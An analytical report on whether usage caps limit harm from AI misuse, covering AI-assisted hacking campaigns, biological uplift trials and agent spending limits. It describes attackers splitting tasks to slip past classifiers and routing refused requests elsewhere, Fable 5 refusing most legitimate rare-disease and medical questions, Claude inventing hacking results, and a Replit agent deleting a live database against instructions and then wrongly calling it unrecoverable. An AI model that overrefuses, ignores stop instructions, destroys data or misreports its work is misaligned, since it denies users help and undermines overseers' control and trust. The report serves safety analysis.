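People therefore approved the riskiest steps, as an autonomy limit would require, but this didn't protect the victims because the people approving were the attackers. More frequent approvals would have slowed the group down. If each Claude job had needed a two-minute check every ten minutes, one person could have supervised only about five jobs at once. The same rule would also slow every honest programmer who uses Claude.

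The report drew criticism as soon as it came out. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would help others recognise the attackers. Jen Easterly, former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked how often people had to intervene and how reliable Claude's work was.

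Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the traces privately. He also told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check what it produced. Anthropic based its 80–90% figure on the pace and volume of activity, which doesn't measure how difficult each part was. The critics are right that the figure makes the campaign sound more automatic than it was.

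The day after announcing the case, Anthropic corrected an error about how fast the attack ran. At the peak of the attack, the AI had made thousands of requests, often several per second, not thousands per second. The difference matters for query limits because three requests a second is 180 a minute, less than 5% of what Anthropic now allows customers on its lowest paid tier.

The group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Even if it had sent three requests a second for all nine hours, it would have made about 97,000 in a day. The copying campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent up to 30 times as many. Espionage against 30 organisations can therefore make up a tiny share of a model's use.

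### What Anthropic has published about later cases

In February 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported that one unidentified person had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican public bodies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the stolen files related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has fewer people than that, so the records presumably include companies or duplicates.

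Some of the named victims dispute the story. Mexico's electoral institute found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied one. Gambit also had a reason to want attention, because it announced $61 million of investment the same day. But Anthropic investigated the claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts, which supports Gambit's central claim that somebody misused Claude.

The other 2026 cases come from Anthropic's September report, which also describes the distillation campaigns. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic chose cases that were notable rather than typical.

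| Operation | Who used the AI | Duration | Known targets and victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | suspected Chinese state group | not given | about 30 targets, a handful breached |
| Mexican public bodies | one unidentified person | about a month | eight bodies, some of which deny or have not found a breach |
| Espionage in Ukraine and elsewhere | Russian-speaking operator, probably linked to Russian intelligence | not given | more than 20 targets, email taken from at least eight organisations |
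| Breach of a software company | suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | about 34 hours for the access tokens | data of about 200 customers, tokens from more than 40 organisations |
| Attacks using one stolen key | suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | about three weeks | a French retail chain breached, at least two other organisations attacked |
| Attacks on AI companies | Russian-speaking criminal | about four days | about 30 targets |
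| Attacks on European political groups | one French-speaking activist | a month | 42 targets, at least 14 breached |
| Espionage and research into software flaws | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | not given | about 50 targets, at least three breached |

An access token is a digital pass that keeps someone logged in. In the software company case, the attackers took more than 2,100 sets of these tokens, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

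Anthropic does not say how many accounts any of these operations used, apart from the one stolen key, so "a few accounts" is a guess based on the small number of people involved. The guess could be wrong, because a reseller in the distillation cases ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic also does not report the number of queries or the time between the first misuse and its detection.

According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse, so we can't calculate what share of all harm these accounts caused. But a few people clearly did a great deal of it. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, pointed out that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them. He warned that without some incentive or legal duty, companies will stop publishing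 such reports.

### Busy accounts and dangerous accounts

Anthropic has studied a larger group of hackers in less detail. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the person behind it, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage. They also counted how many different hacking techniques each account used the model for.

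Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous users are "not always the loudest or the most prolific". The 2025 state group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score, so it explains only about 7% of the variation in risk.

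This is useful but indirect evidence about query limits. The correlation uses the number of techniques rather than queries, and the score reflects how worried Anthropic is about an account, not measured damage. The sample also leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch. Still, if dangerous accounts generally stood out by doing more of everything, the correlation should have been much stronger.

### Why victims per account have no maximum

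Suppose that somebody uses one account to break into m organisations, and that organisation j holds the data of dⱼ others. If none of them overlap, then

organisations affected = (1 + d₁) + (1 + d₂) + … + (1 + dₘ)

A query limit may slow the growth of m, but it has no effect on d, which depends on the victim. The attackers who breached the software company in the table took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That one breach affected about as many organisations as 200 separate break-ins at businesses that hold nobody else's data. In another case, an attacker took data from thousands of customers of a single software vendor.

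The number of individuals affected can be larger still. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. The law caps how much each retail client can commit in the Australian sandbox, but the maximum exposure in a cyberattack depends on the size of the victim's database, which the AI company usually can't know in advance.

A cap on volume works better when each victim takes up some of the model's time. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that ran fake dating profiles on Claude. In two weeks, the profiles sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 each. A cap at half that volume would have meant fewer victims or shorter deceptions. But a data thief doesn't have to talk to the victims, and copying a database of 20 million passengers may take no more queries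 than copying one of 20,000.

Limits on AI autonomy don't cap the harm from cyberattacks. Greater autonomy lets one person run more attacks, but Anthropic found that a human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

Limiting the number of users would help only if it kept out attackers. If a company admitted half of its applicants at random, each attacker would have a 50% chance of getting in. But attackers can apply again under other names, while most honest applicants will wait or use something else, so the cap would probably reduce attacks by less than half.

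### Stolen keys

A program identifies itself to an AI company with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can query the model at the owner's expense. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Customers often expose their keys by accident in published apps or public code. Anthropic says none of the stolen keys in these cases came from its systems.

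Limits that depend on trust in a customer fail when a thief has that customer's API key, because the thief's use is attributed to the customer. Someone who steals a key from a customer on Anthropic's top standard tier gets 400 times the monthly spending allowance of a customer on the lowest tier. The thief also avoids any identity check, because the key's owner has already passed it.

The theft can be hard to notice. If a company normally sends 100,000 requests a day and a thief adds 2,000, the total rises by 2%, which is probably less than the difference between a Monday and a Sunday. Both sets of requests come from the same account, so the AI company must work out which are the thief's. Cancelling the key may also shut down the owner's product, which is serious if the product books hospital appointments.

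One Russian-speaking criminal broke into an AI vendor, took its keys and used them to continue the attack, so the vendor paid for part of it. The criminal also tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

Owners can reduce the damage from a stolen key by giving each program its own key with a small spending limit. A shop's chatbot that needs $50 a month shouldn't have a key that allows $200,000 in spending. This is a sensible use of caps because it limits the shop's bill, but it doesn't limit the harm a thief can do to other people with $50 of answers.

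### What the attackers would have done without AI

Skilled groups were stealing data long before language models existed. If they would have carried out the same attacks without AI, a cap on AI would have prevented none of the harm. Anthropic accounts for this by defining uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it. The company looks for differences in speed, scale and depth. None of its 2026 cases depended on an entirely new technique, and the main change was that attackers needed much less skilled labour.

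On this account, uplift depends on how much labour the attacker already had. Klein estimated that the 2025 campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. A government can hire ten hackers, so Claude may mainly have freed some of its staff to work on other targets. The French-speaking activist had no team, but breached at least 14 organisations and built a search engine to look up a political movement's supporters by name. It used tens of millions of rows of data, much of it from earlier breaches. A single person would probably have managed only a fraction of that without AI.

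If so, caps are most useful against people working alone, who gain the most from AI and may find it hardest to get hundreds of accounts. They are least useful against states, which have other ways to carry out attacks.

The evidence for this is thin because nobody can rerun a campaign without the model. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled of the 832 accounts averaged about 16 techniques, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. The small gap suggests that AI makes up for a lack of skill, but there is no comparable count from before AI. Anthropic also has mixed motives, since such reports make its model look powerful as well as dangerous.

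Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use Claude, an American model, because its developer was likely to notice. She suspected that they wanted publicity. If so, losing access to Claude would have done little to hinder their hacking.

Attackers can also change models. The person who attacked the Mexican agencies turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, although OpenAI says its models refused to help. Open-weight models are another option, since the best of them are only months behind on hacking. Even a perfectly enforced cap on Claude would only remove the advantage Claude gives an attacker over the next best model available.

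### No attacks found on Fable or Mythos

Every cyber case in the September report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and credits their safeguards. If the safeguards are the reason, a domain limit works where user and query limits don't, but there are other possible explanations.

One is timing. The report covers about 274 days, and the public could use Fable 5 for only about 65 of them: three in June before the government's order, and July and August. The activist's campaign was in the spring, before Fable 5 existed. Suppose each of the report's six cyber cases fell at a random time in the period, and an attacker who could use Fable would choose it half the time. Even if Fable's safeguards were useless, there would be a 47% chance that none of the six cases involved it. So the absence of Fable cases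 is weak evidence on its own that the safeguards work.

Zhipu's abandoned attempt to copy Fable's hacking abilities is better evidence that the safeguards work. Account checks had not kept Zhipu's staff out, but the safeguards seem to have deterred them, although they then got help elsewhere.

Limited access probably matters more for Mythos. The criminal who spent days attacking AI companies wanted this kind of access and didn't get it. But the outsiders who used Mythos Preview through a vendor had already shown that the user limit could fail.

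Undetected misuse is also possible. Anthropic can report only the misuse it knows about, and it learned of the Mexican case from an outside firm. A long campaign on Fable would be hard to hide from classifiers that check every request, but a hacker who asked a few careful questions might well escape notice. The most likely explanation for the lack of reported misuse on Fable is a mixture of good safeguards and too little time.

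### Bans as a stopping rule

Anthropic usually responds to an attacker by banning the account. Unlike a cap, a ban sets no limit in advance. In the formula from the Knight Capital case, C + r × t, a ban affects only t, the time it takes to stop.

Published information on how long the attacks lasted is incomplete. In the 2025 case, Anthropic investigated for ten days after detecting the campaign and banned accounts as it found them, but it hasn't said when the campaign began. Attackers used the stolen key for about three weeks, and the activist and the Mexican hacker each continued for about a month. It is unclear from these figures whether a ban ended the misuse or the attacker had already finished.

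In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The 2,100 sets of tokens taken in 34 hours amount to about 62 an hour. If the pace was steady, about 1,500 sets had been taken after one day, and Anthropic would have had to ban the account within about an hour and a half to keep the number below 100.

Banned attackers also keep whatever they have taken. Stolen tokens work until they expire or the victims cancel them, so warning the victims quickly may prevent more harm than banning the attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a case with longer-lasting effects, in which a consultant in Mali used a single subscription to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on models installed on its own computers,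 so banning the account had no effect on it.

Blocking individual requests can stop an attack before it does harm, and Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now does this on its most capable models. But attackers can split a campaign into tasks that each look harmless, as the group behind the 2025 campaign did.

Long campaigns at least give defenders many chances to notice them. If each request had an independent one in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm, a campaign making three requests a second would raise its first alarm after about an hour on average. An attack that needed only 200 requests would have a 98% chance of raising none.

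If Anthropic banned accounts within an hour on weaker evidence, it would catch more hackers in time but would also cut off more customers who had done nothing wrong. Between January and June, it banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of violations and received 398,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2026). It reversed its decision in 42,000 cases, about 11% of the appeals. Some people wrongly banned presumably never appealed.

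Query limits can reduce how much an attacker does before being banned. If detection takes three weeks, a limit of 2,000 requests a day allows 42,000 requests from one account, while a limit of 10,000 allows 210,000. A limit much below 2,000 would start to block ordinary programmers' agents. It is unclear how many breaches 42,000 requests would make possible. Anthropic could estimate the number from its logs and publish it without revealing how the attacks worked, which would give regulators some basis for choosing a limit.

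## Biological misuse and the single harmful answer

A hacking campaign takes many requests, so Anthropic could at least estimate how much damage a given query limit allows. In biology, people worry that one request may be enough. If somebody learned from a model how to start an epidemic, it would hardly matter whether the account was limited to ten queries a day or ten thousand.

The argument has four premises: some knowledge would let a few people cause mass harm, an AI model can supply it, the person who receives it can act on it, and a limit on queries doesn't reduce the harm once that person has the answer. The fourth premise follows easily if a single answer is enough. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether models supply knowledge that would-be attackers lack, and whether a lack of knowledge is what stops them.

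Mass harm is possible because diseases spread. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, one case leads to an average of

1 / (1 − R)

cases in total, counting the first. That is 2 cases when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity or a change in people's behaviour stops it. A small biological difference can thus make an enormous difference to the harm. Doctors know the worst reaction to the acne creams in Utah's trial, but nobody can put a similar figure on a new virus.

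Knowledge alone has not usually been enough, though. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, as Anthropic notes in its September report.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Models have a lot of the relevant knowledge. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties.

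Novices can use some of this knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better on their own, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

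But a test at a computer doesn't involve contaminated samples or cells that die overnight. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a Massachusetts laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. They worked with a harmless virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The others had only the internet, and nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

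| | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks, but with nine successes in total, the difference means little. The group did better at growing cells and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

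Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the 37 sessions that a typical participant attended. Heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. This counts against the single-answer argument, at least for novices, since hundreds of answers weren't enough for most of them. A query limit would also do little, because 23 prompts a day is about 1% of the roughly 2,000 at which a limit would start to block ordinary programmers' agents.

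The trial was too small to be conclusive. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also provided a laboratory and materials, which made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. However, the models tested are now more than a year old. They often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the skills of virologists, but much weaker evidence about late-2026 models.

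### One missing answer for an expert

Novices are also the people for whom a single answer is least likely to be enough. Suppose that a project has five necessary steps, and that sᵢ is the chance of getting through step i. If the steps are independent, then

chance of success = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅

Now suppose an AI model raises the chance of success at one step from 10% to 90%. A novice with a 10% chance at each of the other four steps goes from a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing the project to 9 in 100,000. An expert with a 90% chance at each of the others goes from 6.6% to 59%. Both become nine times as likely to succeed, but only the expert's project becomes likely to work. The single-answer argument is strongest for somebody who already has the skills and materials and is stuck on one problem. Few people are in that position, and most of them don't want to hurt anyone.

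No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists, and the available evidence comes from work at a computer. In tests described by the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), general biologists working with Mythos matched the scores of specialists. They took 16 hours to do analysis that would otherwise have taken an estimated 72.5 working days. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the models as able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons. It judged them below its threshold for help with new kinds of weapons, but this was less clear than for earlier models.

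SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains why good scores may be less alarming in biology than in hacking. A model can find a software flaw, write the attack and run it, but in biology somebody still has to get the materials and equipment and carry out the work. Forecasters seem to agree that these barriers matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Massachusetts trial found a fivefold uplift. They presumably expected less than a fivefold rise because laboratory skill is only one barrier and some outbreaks start with accidents, though a doubled risk of an epidemic would still be very serious.

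The physical barriers could also weaken. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply once people can connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. A novice could then buy some of the skill the participants lacked.

### The researchers Anthropic banned

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could contribute to weapons. Anthropic believes no company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Anthropic banned them largely because they had hidden their locations to use Claude from countries where it isn't available.

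One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic thinks these models provided mostly clerical help. In another case, a customer of a reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application, in about an hour, on how pox viruses evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the project concerned weakening a virus.

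The shorter conversation probably gave more scientific help than the one with thousands of messages. A query limit would have treated the researcher in the longer conversation as the greater danger.

Neither case shows that a model gave anyone the missing piece needed to build a weapon, and Anthropic doesn't take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases do show that scientists with their own laboratories want these models enough to evade the rules. One reseller built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

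### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Even if a disastrous answer is extremely unlikely, a popular model gives a huge number of answers. Let p be the chance that any one query leads to a catastrophe and N the number of queries. If the chances are independent, the formula is the same as for a leak of LLaMA's weights:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is one in ten million.

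| Queries allowed | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number of catastrophes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 63% | 1 |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 10 |

Lowering the cap from a million queries to 100,000 makes a catastrophe about a tenth as likely but no less severe. A general-purpose service also couldn't operate under the lower cap, because at a billion queries a day, customers would reach it in about nine seconds.

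The size of the loss is uncertain too, and biological losses are probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total. As an invented example, suppose every harmful incident costs at least $1,000 and each tenfold increase in cost is ten times rarer. One incident in ten then costs more than $10,000, and one in 1,000 costs more than $1 million. If x is the minimum cost and M the maximum, the average cost is

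x × (1 + ln(M / x))

With a maximum, M, of $1 trillion, the average comes to about $21,700. Incidents costing more than $1 million contribute about two-thirds of it, but a regulator who studied 100 incidents would have only a 10% chance of seeing one of them, so the regulator's estimate would probably be far too low. The average also depends on M, which nobody knows for an epidemic.

Another weakness of the formula is that it treats queries as independent, each with the same small chance of causing harm. But attackers choose their questions, and they can reword one that failed, try a different model or tell each other what worked. Suppose instead that there is a 9.5% chance that the safeguards have a flaw that a determined attacker will find within 1,000 tries. Reducing the total from a million queries to 100,000 would then leave the risk at 9.5%, as long as the attacker still gets 1,000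 of them. If the queries were independent, the same reduction would cut the risk from 9.5% to 1%.

### What a small trial can reveal

A developer might start with a low cap, watch what happens and raise the cap if nothing goes wrong. This works well for common problems. For rare ones, a clean record proves surprisingly little. If a trial of n queries produces no harmful event, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is roughly

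3 / n

So 10,000 queries without an event are compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, because that rate would still produce no events about 5% of the time. Over a billion queries, it would produce about 300,000 events. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, the developer would need about 30 million queries without an event.

Even this assumes that the trial has the same mix of users as the full release. If one user in a million is dangerous, a trial with 10,000 users has a 1% chance of including one. The developer must also recognise an event when it happens, but somebody who gets a dangerous answer in March might not use it for years, so the trial would look safe in April.

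In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, describe a way to learn more from a small test. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a query that it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The researchers therefore estimate the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, rather than recording one answer as safe or harmful. They then look at how this probability rises among the riskiest queries as the test gets larger.

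If Q(n) is roughly the probability for the riskiest query out of n, they found that it often follows the pattern

−log Q(n) ≈ A / n^k

They estimate A and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in a million chance. The number of zeros has fallen from 8 to 6, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies the number of zeros by three-quarters. The forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is 4.5 zeros, or about one in 32,000, and for the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 2,400. A developer could forecast this risk without having received a harmful answer.

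To get the total risk, Jones and colleagues let each query have its own probability pᵢ:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

They tested their forecasts on several Claude models, using queries asking for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. Forecasts for the riskiest query across a wider range of tests were that accurate 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

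That is impressive for predicting events that hadn't yet happened, but a tenfold error matters for a catastrophe, since a forecast risk of 1% could really be 10%. Some of the errors were larger. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 10,000 test queries to a billion is a 100,000-fold one. The simulated attackers did not learn from failure, and the later queries came from the same source as the test queries. Most of the tests measured the probability of a particular phrase or keyword, which is a rough substitute for measuring useful help.

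Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live use, to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. A query cap based on that estimate would be much better than one based on guesswork. The developer could stop running the model or improve its safeguards when the estimated probability passed, say, 1%. The cap would limit that probability but would not limit the harm itself.

### Blocking biological questions

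A domain limit lowers p instead of N. If a classifier stopped 99% of dangerous answers, p would fall from one in ten million to one in a billion, which in the formula has the same effect as cutting the number of queries by 99%. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* argues that developers shouldn't wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong such safeguards need to be.

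Anthropic blocked almost all biology when it launched Fable 5 in June. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured what honest users lost as a result. Their tests included questions from medical exams and research papers, images of diseased tissue and lists of patients' symptoms.

| Test | Questions | Fable 5's refusal rate |
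| --- | --- | --- |
| MedXpertQA, specialist exams (text) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedQA, medical licensing exams | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA, research papers | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| PathVQA, tissue images | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench, rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in the text tests. All three correctly answered 215 of the 258 licensing exam questions that Fable 5 missed, so most of those misses were avoidable. Fable 5 refused mostly questions about basic science rather than patients. Its refusals on rare diseases were harder to explain. For example, it answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, but refused a third. When the researchers reworded the prompt for the 1,115 refused cases, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them.

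A doctor trying to identify a child's rare disease loses valuable help when a model refuses 99% of such cases. An older model is supposed to take over blocked requests, which would reduce the loss, but Okonkwo and colleagues, who used the API, found no sign that it had answered in any of the 1,945 refusals they recorded.

On 7 August, after these tests, Anthropic narrowed the block. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. If refusals on the licensing exams fell by the same proportion, Fable 5 would now refuse about 33 of the 1,273 questions instead of 222. But Anthropic doesn't give the absolute rate of false alarms or the rate at which dangerous requests get through. It says only that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests. Virology, toxicology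 and molecular design remain blocked, so the company accepts that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 5, the model that drafted the pox virus application in an hour. Anthropic judges Opus 5 to be less capable in biology and therefore less useful to an attacker, and Opus 5 has its own classifiers. Even so, the domain limit only reduces the help people can get.

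*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested BioSafe-Guard, a research classifier rather than a commercial one, against attackers who spread a harmful request over several messages. The classifier flagged 51.1% of these conversations at the first message and 97.8% by the third. This is a good result if the first message is only background, as it may well be in such a conversation, but flagging the third message is too late if the first answer already contains what the attacker needs.

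In the same study, the classifier raised false alarms about three proteins with medical or research uses, including one relevant to research on preventing blood clots. The missed cases had a similar cause, since many proteins can be both useful and dangerous. A stricter classifier would miss fewer dangerous proteins but block more medical work. Anthropic faced the same difficulty in two of its September cases, where scientists used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Some toxins can be made into painkillers, and the classifiers were designed to let most of the work through.

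### Approving biologists

Anthropic concludes from these cases that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has approved. Biologists can apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which also covers the vetted-access model described on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

OpenAI has two similar arrangements. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply for wider use of its ordinary models by describing themselves and their planned work. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate family of models for more advanced work. Its Discovery level covers everyday tasks such as analysing data and planning experiments, and its Research level gives access to stronger models after a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly even though their model is weaker, which makes sense if they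 have passed fewer checks.

Approved organisations may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work and may not offer it to outsiders. That rule forbids the kind of resale that Anthropic found, though OpenAI still has to detect violations. The approval process also excludes some honest researchers. Laboratories at American universities have their own route to access, but others need a business agreement with OpenAI, and an individual can't get access just by buying a subscription.

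Neither company seems to have published how many organisations it has approved or how often it wrongly accepts or rejects one. Wrongful acceptances matter more than usual here because vetting selects people who can act on an answer. In the five-step example, a malicious expert with AI has a 59% chance of success, compared with 9 in 100,000 for a malicious novice. One malicious expert is therefore as dangerous as about 6,500 malicious novices, so vetting lowers the total risk only if it keeps out malicious experts very reliably.

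Approval gives the company a name and an institution to investigate, which should deter some people. It is less useful when the institution itself is behind the misuse. Most of Biopreparat's scientists thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have described their work honestly on an application and passed a check of their qualifications.

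## Spending limits on AI agents and the Hugging Face incident

An AI agent takes actions itself, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, whereas a scientist who gets an answer from a model still has to do the laboratory work. Personal agents like OpenAI's Dots can already shop and send emails through accounts that their users connect. A limit on an agent therefore has to cover what it does as well as what it writes, and its spending is the easiest thing to limit.

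### How a purchase mandate works

Payment companies began building limits for agents in 2025. Visa and Mastercard give the agent a substitute card number that works only under conditions the cardholder sets. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates, digital records of what the user has approved. The user can sign for a specific basket of goods at a set price, or sign in advance for a kind of purchase, with a maximum price and an expiry date.

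Suppose a user lets an agent spend $200 at one shoe shop by Friday. If the agent's payments are a₁, a₂ and so on, the payment system should approve the nth payment only if

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ 200

and only if the money is going to that shop before the deadline. The system has to add the payments up, because a limit of $200 on each payment would allow ten payments of $200. The signature protects the figure, since anyone who changed $200 to $2,000 would make the signature invalid. A fake web page might trick the agent into buying the wrong thing, but it can't trick the agent into spending more, because the agent doesn't do the checking.

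This reproduces the Australian limit on a small scale. Each dollar spent can lose at most a dollar, the total loss is the sum of the individual losses, every payment counts against one mandate, and the mandate expires. As with the prepaid cards, the ceiling depends on the security of the computers that store it. The ceiling also covers only payments made under the mandate. If the agent can also log in to a shop that has the user's ordinary card on file, the $200 limit doesn't apply there.

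The law on disputed charges is less settled. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, so banks and shops bear most of the loss from stolen cards. But a user who told an agent to buy shoes, and got ugly ones, did authorise a purchase. Under the American rules for debit cards, if a customer gives someone their card, that person's payments count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. It is unclear how far this applies to software. A signed mandate helps by recording what the user agreed to. If a $250 charge went through despite the limit, the user would have a strong case, but an ugly pair for $180 is probably the user's problem. In both cases the dispute decides only who bears the loss, as compensation does in the British sandbox.

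### What a $200 cap leaves out

Now give the same $200 limit to an agent that helps to run a small business. The figures are invented.

| What the agent does | Amount the cap counts | Possible loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys the wrong office supplies | $200 | $200 |
| Pays a $150 deposit and accepts a year's lease at $400 a month | $150 | $4,950 |
| Emails the customer list to a stranger | $0 | no clear maximum |
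| Deletes the order records | $0 | no clear maximum |

The lease resembles insurance in the Australian sandbox, where the cap applies to the premium rather than the value of the insured house. The payment system could refuse the later instalments, but the business might still owe them, because in most American states software can form a binding contract even if no person has read the terms. The email and the deletion cost nothing, so no spending limit would affect them.

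A similar deletion happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically and to add a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss.

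Lemkin's instruction was an autonomy limit, but it was only text that the agent was supposed to follow, and nothing outside the agent enforced it.

### Approvals, permissions and backups

One remedy is to have a person approve each action. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and each approval takes ten seconds, the approvals take about 83 minutes, and someone who has approved 400 harmless actions will probably not read the 401st carefully. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, therefore has an "auto-review" mode. OpenAI says a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions, then either blocks it or refers it to the user. This saves time, but the second model can also miss harmful actions. If it refers 90% of them to the user and the user rejects 90% of those, 19% still go ahead.

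Permissions are stricter, because an agent whose database account can only read records can't delete them, whatever it has misunderstood. With Replit's separation of test and live databases, an agent that works only on the test copy can destroy only that copy. These restrictions come close to capping this kind of loss, but they also make the agent less useful, since somebody else has to change the live app.

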